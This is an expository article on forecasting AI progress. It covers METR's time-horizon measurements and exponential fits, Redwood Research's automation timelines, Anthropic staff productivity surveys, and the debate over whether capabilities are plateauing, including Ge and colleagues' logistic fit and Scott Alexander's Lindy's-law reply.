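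He took further steps to estimate when AI research would be automated. At 170 days per doubling, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. He expected it to take more than another year before AI could do all research engineering, and perhaps three to 18 months after that before it could do all AI research. He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, partly because steady growth had made him more confident in extending the trend.

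Greenblatt also disagreed with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about the shape of the curve. He gave a 10% or 15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as his 170-day trend before AI could reliably do month-long tasks. He estimated Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%.

One reader asked whether he was concluding too much from a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. The worry was reasonable. Half a year after GPT-5, the 170-day trend gives just under 5 hours, but Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours.

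In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April 2026, Greenblatt expected AI progress to be a good deal faster in 2026 than in 2025. He had previously expected it to be a little slower, but Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and Opus 4.6 had all beaten his expectations. Models released late in 2025 had also shortened his estimate of that year's doubling time from the 135 days he calculated in August to about 107 days, or 3.5 months. Over 15 months, his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 had fallen from 25% to 15% and then risen to about 26%. Greenblatt warns that these numbers are not very stable and says his views had shifted a moderate amount in the previous week.

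The clearest mistake Greenblatt found in his earlier thinking was underestimating AI performance on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He had expected horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but they now looked about 20 times as long. An agent working on such a task can write its own tests and keep fixing its work until they pass, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. He estimated that by 1 March the 50% horizon on these tasks was already between a month and several years.

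Greenblatt was more cautious about how much AI was speeding up AI research. *My picture of the present in AI*, also from April, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR did not expect substantial acceleration either. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the change. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so its range overlaps with Greenblatt's only at 1.3.

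### Working back from Anthropic's date

When Redwood Research published *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* in November 2025, Anthropic was the only AI company Redwood knew of with an official forecast for very advanced AI. In March 2025, Anthropic had told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The term meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

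Anthropic predicted powerful AI without giving a curve or a clear probability, so Redwood Research supplied both. It assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance and that powerful AI includes systems that can do virtually all AI research without human help. The prediction has failed if AI obviously can't do this by the start of July 2027. To get a curve, Redwood Research compressed the timeline of the AI 2027 scenario to 60% of its length and worked backwards from March 2027.

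| Date | Work that AI would do at the company | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Most engineering tasks that take a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Most that take two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Most that take many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | – |
| February 2027 | Virtually all AI research | – |

For the time horizon to grow from one working day to ten between March and June, it would have to double every 27 days. METR's long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of only 16 hours at the end of 2026, and an 80% horizon of three hours. Redwood Research considered several ways progress could outrun that trend. AI might speed up its own development, but probably not by enough at this level of ability. Growth could become superexponential, but that shift would have to be almost complete within the next two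 doublings. Breakthroughs large enough to break the trend seemed to come roughly once a decade. Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

The evidence from autumn 2026 falls far short of the September row. In October, by OpenAI's own estimate, its agents still failed most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart would predict. These are another company's tasks and include research as well as engineering, but Anthropic staff also told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting people.

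Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also forecast that AI would write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this had not come true, though it calls the situation somewhat complicated. It also doubts that the share of code written by AI means much. Claude was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed in 2025, yet staff said it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

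### How staff rate their own speed

Staff have since reported much larger gains. The first figure in the table comes from Redwood Research, the next two from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and the last two from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which summarises METR's November assessment.

| When | Model used | Productivity reported by Anthropic staff |
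|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median) |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 4 times (geometric mean) |
| A few months before October 2026 | Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Most capable internal model | About 12 times |

Different people answered in each round, and the questions may have differed too, so an exponential fitted to these numbers, which would double about every four months, may not reflect a real trend. The Opus 4.6 survey had 16 respondents, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that this survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, and criticised its size, framing and coarse questions. The Mythos Preview figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. The 12-fold figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews,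 and covers only people who used the most capable model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Greenblatt worked out what a literal fourfold gain would mean in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Suppose everyone at a company works X times as fast but has no extra computing power for experiments. He estimates that algorithms would then improve X^0.55 times as fast. About two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, so the new pace, as a multiple of the old one, is

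(2/3)·X^0.55 + 1/3

With X = 4, the result is 1.75. Greenblatt's guess for X was about 1.55, which gives 1.18. If he believed X was 4, his median for a fully automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

With X = 12, progress would be almost three times as fast, well above METR's central estimate of two. Doubling the pace requires an X of only 5.3, or about 4.2 if, as METR estimates, AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Staff have therefore probably overstated their gains, but the formula can't confirm this because its result depends on the exponent. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, and with an exponent of 0.37 a 12-fold gain would double the pace of progress.

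Anthropic had assumed a much weaker link between the gains staff report and the pace of progress. When it announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times the gain it then observed, or roughly a 40-fold gain on the staff's scale. Six months later, METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, while staff reported a 12-fold gain.

METR's early-2025 experiment provides direct evidence that people overrate how much AI helps them. Developers overestimated its effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers from the original group and by 4% for new recruits, though both results are consistent with no effect. The true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most may have dropped out of the experiment.

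Speed is also a poor guide to value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand, but they might never have built it without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

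METR also asked these workers to extrapolate. Their median estimates of the value multiplier were 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5. Linear extrapolation from the first two figures would give 2.7, and exponential extrapolation 3.1. The forecast is below both, much like the trend damping that Harvey and Reimers found in the laboratory. However, the workers estimated the 2025 figure from memory, and if they remembered it as too low, the trend would look steeper to them than it was.

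Counting output avoids relying on opinion, but it can overstate productivity gains. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), first author on METR's original time-horizon study, argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Other METR staff disagree.

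### Forecasts that outsiders cannot check

A better test of laboratory staff would compare their predictions for a model with its eventual scores. According to METR's list of the material it received, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic shared "forecasts of a future model's metrics". The public version of METR's assessment does not give those forecasts alongside results, so no public record shows whether inside knowledge makes staff more accurate.

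Laboratory staff can extrapolate from data that outsiders don't have. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models in its series between July and October 2026. Adding data from new internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. An outsider fitting the same curve to public models would have missed the most recent points, which matter most for deciding whether a trend has changed.

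In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

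The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, and investors tend to reward signs of fast progress. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated how much progress was accelerating.

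## Exponential fits to the length of tasks AI can complete

Many forecasters, including Cotra and Greenblatt, start from METR's time-horizon trend, which METR fits with an exponential. The doubling time was about seven months in METR's first paper and is about 3.6 months in its latest update. AI progress sped up in between, but METR also changed its tasks and measured different models, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

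### Why METR chose an exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted their curve to 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 (February 2019), with a 50% horizon of two seconds, to o3 (April 2025), with a horizon of 110 minutes. METR first published the paper in March 2025 and added o3 in a later version. The fit gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and an R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.96.

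GPT-4 alone shows why linear and hyperbolic curves fitted much worse. It came out in March 2023 and had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's original tasks. The table gives the horizon each curve implies for GPT-4 if the curve passes exactly through GPT-2 and o3.

| Curve through GPT-2 and o3 | Implied horizon for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 73 minutes |
| Exponential | 7 minutes |
| Hyperbola | 6 seconds |

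The straight line has to rise by about 18 minutes every year, which puts it far too high in the middle of the period. The hyperbola is far too low there because it stays close to zero for years. After growing 3,300-fold in six years, it has only 1/3,300 of its original time left before it becomes infinite, which happens less than a day after o3's release.

All three curves have two constants, so extra flexibility does not explain why the exponential fit best. Kwa and colleagues avoided curves with more constants because of the risk of overfitting.

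A high R² does not rule out a bend in the trend. The horizons span 11.7 doublings, and if the models lie evenly across that range, an R² of 0.96 still leaves a typical model off the line by a factor of about 1.6, or four or five months of progress. Kwa and colleagues saw a possible bend at the end of their data. The model o3 lay further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and they thought growth might have been faster since 2024.

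METR was more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. If METR picks easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. The slope also hardly changed when METR used an 80% success rate, which gave a doubling time of 204 days.

### The forecast of a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. They concluded that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the trend continued and the results carried over to real work.

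Extrapolating from o3's horizon gives an earlier date. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days each, which leads to the end of 2028. The regression gives a later date because o3 was above the fitted line. If growth followed the 2024–2025 trend instead, a one-month horizon would probably arrive in 2027, or possibly in late 2026.

Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the one-month horizon would arrive only 3.3 doublings, or about 1.9 years, later.

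### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its estimates. It used 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this made little difference.

METR remeasured 14 models and recalculated the doubling time from three starting points. It had not retested the models from before 2023, so for the longest trend it combined their old horizons with the new ones.

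| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The starting date affects the doubling time more than the change of tasks does. With the new tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Changing the tasks shortens the doubling times of the two more recent trends by about a fifth.

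The estimated doubling time can depend heavily on which model the calculation starts from. METR's data include two versions of GPT-4, one from March 2023 with a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the new tasks and one from November 2023 with a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled every 151 days on average from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, but every 116 days from the second, because the first calculation includes eight more months in which the horizon barely changed.

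The new tasks steepened the trend because they lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones'. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Another equally reasonable choice of tasks could have produced a somewhat different doubling time.

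### Measurement error near the top of the range

To estimate a 50% horizon well, METR needs tasks that a model usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails, but it is running out of tasks that the best models usually fail. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table compares it with four earlier models on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks.

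| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3–66 | 12 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which is about two years of progress at the original pace, or 13 months at the pace METR reported in November 2026. It extends much further above the estimate than below it because the longest tasks take people only about 30 hours. METR therefore has no failures on longer tasks to show where the model's ability ends.

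In an interview quoted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have changed METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20 hours. The estimate later dropped to 12 hours, probably because METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model's regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less (METR, 2026).

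An error that affects only the newest model tilts the trend instead of shifting it. A regression on the five models in the table gives a doubling time of 109 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon were at the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours instead of 12, the doubling time would be 150 days. At the high end, 66 hours, it would be 70 days. Those results range from a modest speed-up over the original trend to growth three times as fast. A regression that goes back to 2019 is much less sensitive to an error in one model, but it is slower to reflect a real change of pace.

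Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs. METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated how long the rest would take.

### One exponential or two

By November 2026 METR had harder tasks with answers that are easy to check. On these tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR also added more open-ended work, and models did worse on it. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced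 none that METR's staff considered useful.

Measured horizons are now well above the original trend. A line that doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 passes through 2.6 hours in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is twice that. By November 2026 the line reaches about seven hours, roughly a quarter of the horizon METR measured on its harder tasks.

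A single exponential fitted to 2019 to 2025 gives a doubling time of about 196 days, but this averages a slower period and a faster one. Between GPT-2 and the first GPT-4, the horizon doubled every 200 to 220 days, depending on which tasks METR used for GPT-4, and it has grown much faster since. Epoch AI also found that several measures of capability clearly accelerated around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and use them to train models, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

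It is less clear that growth has kept accelerating since 2024. The latest doubling time, 110 days, lies between January's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Two exponentials with a break around 2024 would fit all these figures reasonably well. So would some smoother curves, such as the steepening ones that *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found to fit about as well as an exponential.

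Part of the apparent speed-up may also come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from two to 30 minutes. GPT-4's horizon was near the start of that range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was past the end, so horizons could have grown quickly in 2024 without an equally large gain in ability.

The choice between the old pace and the new one now makes less difference to the predicted date of a one-month horizon. Going from 27 hours to one month (167 hours) takes 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, AI would get there in about September 2027, and at seven months each, in about mid-2028. Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2028 as the early end of their 80% interval.

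### The slowdown expected for 2026

Soon after Time Horizon 1.1 came out, some observers argued that the fast growth would not last. Horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, up from a little over threefold before 2024. The observers attributed the difference to reinforcement learning, which companies could scale up very quickly while it used only a small part of their training compute. Once it used a large part, it could grow only as fast as their total computing power, so the observers expected growth to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time by the end of that year or during 2027.

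Growth would then have returned to its old rate, but horizons would have stayed about ten times as long as on the old trend, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months produces 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4. On a logarithmic chart, the trend would be two parallel lines joined by a steeper stretch.

The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November counts against this forecast, but an average over many months can hide a recent slowdown. The horizons themselves are also inconclusive. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours. If the doubling time had then lengthened steadily from 3.5 to seven months over the next year, the horizon would have reached about 28 hours, compared with 57 if it had stayed at 3.5 months. METR's figure of 27 hours is close to the slowdown case, but it comes from harder tasks, on which Opus 4.5 would probably also have had a shorter horizon.

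The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is better evidence, because it compares models on one scale before and after October 2025. Infobae gives its 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Progress at Anthropic therefore sped up when observers had predicted it would begin to slow. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. Its main explanation was AI's help with research, which the same observers had said could prove them wrong.

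The comparison covers only one company and mostly tasks that are easy to check. METR also thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about that. The forecast for 2026 looks wrong, at least for Anthropic, but a slowdown in 2027 remains possible.

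### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the time each task takes a human as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in these times in November 2026, the intervals around the horizons became 14% wider, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is about as large as the usual difference between one person and another.

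The doubling time is stable because an error that changes every task length by the same factor cancels out. If people need 2.3 times as long as METR estimates for every task, one model's horizon rises from 1 hour to 2.3 hours and a later model's from 2 hours to 4.6 hours. The later horizon is still twice the earlier one, so the doubling took the same amount of time.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger programmers to its harder tasks, which could cause such an error. Suppose these programmers completed eight-hour tasks in half the time that the people timed on short tasks would have needed, and that this advantage shrank steadily to nothing for one-minute tasks. The range from one minute to eight hours, which METR counts as 8.9 doublings, would really span 9.9. Horizons would be growing about 11% faster than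 METR estimates, and a doubling time of 207 days would become 186.

METR leaves out failed human attempts, which may bias the slope in the same direction. Including them raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. Kwa and colleagues note that people failed more than half the time on many of the longer tasks, so using only successful attempts may underestimate how long those tasks take and how fast AI is progressing. But they also paid people in a way that rewarded giving up early, and the time someone spends on a task before quitting to start another is weak evidence of how long the task takes.

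Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for which engineers had estimated repair times instead of measuring them. Horizons on these tasks doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The engineers' estimates were especially low for the easiest repairs, which probably made the weaker models' horizons too short and later growth too steep.

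## The case that the curve is levelling off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. The three University of Pennsylvania researchers made this case in February 2026, shortly after METR released Time Horizon 1.1. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons and found that its inflection point had already passed. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and did not claim to have a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible.

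A later version with a firmer subtitle, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### A logistic curve through 15 models

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted this curve:

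horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set how steep the curve is and when it bends. Fitting these three constants to minimise the squared errors, measured in minutes, put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR had reported that its own logistic fits put the inflection point far in the future.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, the models released just before and just after the inflection date, so the fitted ceiling is about 3.5 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, had already reached about four fifths of that ceiling.

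### Base models multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues knew that a good fit to past data could not settle the question, so they also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. In their other model, the horizon is a product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B is the capability of the base model, which comes mainly from its size and training data. R is the contribution of training the model to reason step by step, and is zero for models without that training. B and R each follow their own logistic curve over time. Because the parts multiply, the same reasoning training adds more minutes to a strong base model than to a weak one.

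The fit put the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, base models improved exponentially until scaling them up became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the overall trend going. Gains from reasoning would soon flatten too, and progress would stop without another breakthrough of similar size. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

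Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version in which capability is the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Roughly, the product looks exponential until the last curve flattens. Before the first inflection point, every curve is growing exponentially, and the product grows k times as fast as any one of them. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can grow at most fourfold.

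Between those points the product is approximately

exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

where x is time and α is the gap between inflection points. The growth rate is then k − x/α, which is roughly the number of components that have not yet levelled off. With four components, the doubling time is twice as long once two have flattened and four times as long when only one is still growing. The curve therefore bends downward on a logarithmic axis throughout this period, whereas METR's horizons bent upward after 2024. The fitted model can produce an upward bend, because reasoning contributes nothing before o1-preview and then a great deal. The simplified version in the theorem can't.

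The theorem assumes a fixed number of components, each with a ceiling, so their product must also have one. This is not evidence that a plateau is near, because the date of the plateau comes entirely from the fit to METR's data. The two fits place the last inflection point a year apart.

### What the reported errors can show

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, which is in squared minutes. The last column of the table gives its square root, a rough measure of the typical error in minutes.

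| Curve | What the fit minimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Squared error in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Misfit to passes and failures on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | Misfit to passes and failures on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
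| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Misfit to passes and failures on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The logistic curve's error is less than a tenth of the exponential's, but only the logistic was fitted to minimise the error measure in the table. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, so when its error is measured in minutes, almost all of it comes from the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also acknowledge that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, which favours curves with more constants.

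The last row shows that these numbers are weak evidence about the shape of the trend. A product of two exponential parts becomes a plain exponential when reasoning has no effect, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve. Its error is more than eight times as large because the fitting procedure minimized something other than this error.

The exponential's total error is also small compared with the uncertainty in a single model's time horizon. An average squared error of 340 across 15 models adds up to about 5,100, which one miss of 71 minutes could produce. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

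A fairer test fits both curves to the horizons in minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the original horizons of eight of the 15 models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For those eight, the best logistic has a mean squared error of about 48 and the best exponential about 98. The logistic still fits better, partly because it has an extra constant, but the exponential's error is now about twice as large rather than twelve times.

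The logistic's advantage also comes with a worse fit to the older models. METR measured a horizon of 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4. The logistic gives less than half a minute, while the exponential gives 4.6 minutes.

Scoring forecasts on later data avoids some of these problems, but the comparison Epoch AI published in April 2026 did not include a logistic curve or any other curve with a ceiling. Two of its eight candidates, the piecewise line and the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, could still have shown a slowdown. Instead, on three of four measures, Epoch AI found that reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the boost from reasoning was already running out. On the fourth measure, a machine-learning test that gives models only five attempts and no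 outside tools, progress did not speed up.

### The models that came afterwards

The 15 models in Ge and colleagues' paper do not include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was already public when they finished the paper. In December 2025, METR estimated that model's 50% time horizon at more than an hour above the paper's fitted ceiling (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*).

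Adding Opus 4.5 to the eight models in the refit removes the ceiling. The error keeps shrinking as the ceiling rises, so the best logistic curve becomes indistinguishable from an exponential. The refit is therefore weak evidence for a plateau, since one additional model can overturn it. Opus 4.5 doesn't rule out a plateau either, because its 95% interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes. One reader of the announcement noticed that the model had passed only about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of those between four and 16 hours, which suggests that the estimate was noisy.

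Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours was much harder to reconcile with the fitted logistic curve, because even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the curve's ceiling. METR's original exponential was no closer at that point, at 2.6 hours compared with a little over three for the logistic, but it kept rising and could eventually reach 12 hours. METR later measured 27 hours on harder tasks, which is nearly eight times the logistic's ceiling.

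The model with two components has also done badly so far. After the inflection point the model assigns to reasoning, the reasoning factor can't double. Yet Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as before October 2025, according to the METR assessment that Infobae summarises.

Other sceptics accept that AI is still improving but argue that it is doing so more slowly than METR's chart suggests. Naam relies on data from inside AI companies, where the work is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Putting those four figures into METR's formula, with each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October,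 a doubling time of about five months. This is longer than the 3.6 months METR reports for its own tasks, but two dates are too few to show whether growth is slowing.

The plateau that Ge and colleagues fitted has proved wrong, but two of their points still hold. The data alone could not rule out a plateau in early February 2026, and they still can't rule one out at a much higher level, because early data provide little information about a ceiling. Also, if every source of improvement eventually runs out, the trend can continue only as long as new ones keep appearing.

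### Forecasts that called the flattening too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply published in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential ends but objects to assuming that it ends just when someone happens to be analysing it. Several well-known forecasts contain that mistake.

United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates repeatedly showed the decline slowing from about the date of the projection. Birth rates mostly kept falling at the same pace. The decline has to level off at some point, and Alexander thinks it may have done so in South Korea the previous year, but birth rates were still falling in Colombia and Chile.

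The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* made a similar error with solar power. Edition after edition projected that the amount of new solar capacity added each year would stay flat or drop a little, but it kept growing. Alexander puts the logistic fit by Ge and colleagues in the same category and ranks it the worst of the three.

These examples show that experts can call a flattening too early many times in a row, but not how often that happens, because Alexander chose cases where the forecasts had failed. Trends also slow when people expect them to, or sooner. World population growth sped up for centuries, but the growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since, so anyone who extended the exponential from that decade would have been badly wrong. The carbon-removal forecasts in the XPT erred in the same direction. Judging whether people call a flattening too early more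 often than too late would require a list of trends chosen without knowing how they ended.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander prefers to predict the end of a trend by understanding what drives it. An epidemiologist, for example, can estimate when an outbreak will peak from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it. For people who lack that understanding, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

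The reasoning is that an observer is unlikely to arrive at a special moment. Another eruption of a geyser within the hour seems likely if it last erupted ten minutes ago, but very unlikely if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, because a visitor would have had to arrive at the very end of a very long cycle.

People usually date the era of rapidly scaled-up language models from 2019, so in 2026 it was seven years old. Alexander concludes that the trend should last another seven years on average, and that the chance of it ending within two years is 22%. The 22% assumes that the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few last enormously longer than the rest. After seven years, the probability that a trend survives at least r more years is

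P = (7/(7 + r))^a

where a larger exponent a means fewer very long-lived trends. With a = 1, the chance of surviving two more years is 7/9, so the chance of ending sooner is 2/9, or 22%. The chance of surviving seven more years is one half.

Seven years is therefore the median, and "on average" is correct only in that sense. When a = 1, the mean remaining life is infinite because rare, very long-lived trends dominate it. A mean of seven years requires a = 2, which raises the chance of ending within two years to 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%, and lowers the median to 2.9 years. Alexander's two numbers are consistent if seven years is the median, but a reader who takes it for the mean will infer a different distribution.

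Even with a = 1, the rule allows for a very wide range of outcomes. It gives a 5% chance that the trend ends within four and a half months and a 5% chance that it lasts more than another 133 years.

### Objections to treating AI as a black box

The result depends on when the trend started, which Lindy's law doesn't specify. If it started with modern deep learning in 2010, it is 16 years old and has an 11% chance of ending within two years. The faster growth that began with reasoning models in 2024 is only about two years old, so its chance of ending in that time is 50%. A forecaster should use the younger trend to estimate whether horizons will keep doubling every few months, but can use an older one to estimate whether AI will keep improving at all.

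The rule also assumes that people look at a trend at a random point in its life, but they are more likely to notice one after it has become conspicuous. Most people hear about a fad near its peak, so widespread discussion of it suggests that less than half of its life remains. The same may be true of AI progress, since far more people were analysing it in 2026 than in 2019.

No one has shown that the lifetimes of technological trends follow a Pareto distribution. Human lifetimes don't follow one, and nobody expects a 100-year-old to live to 200. Alexander admits he doesn't know what the assumption would mean for AI.

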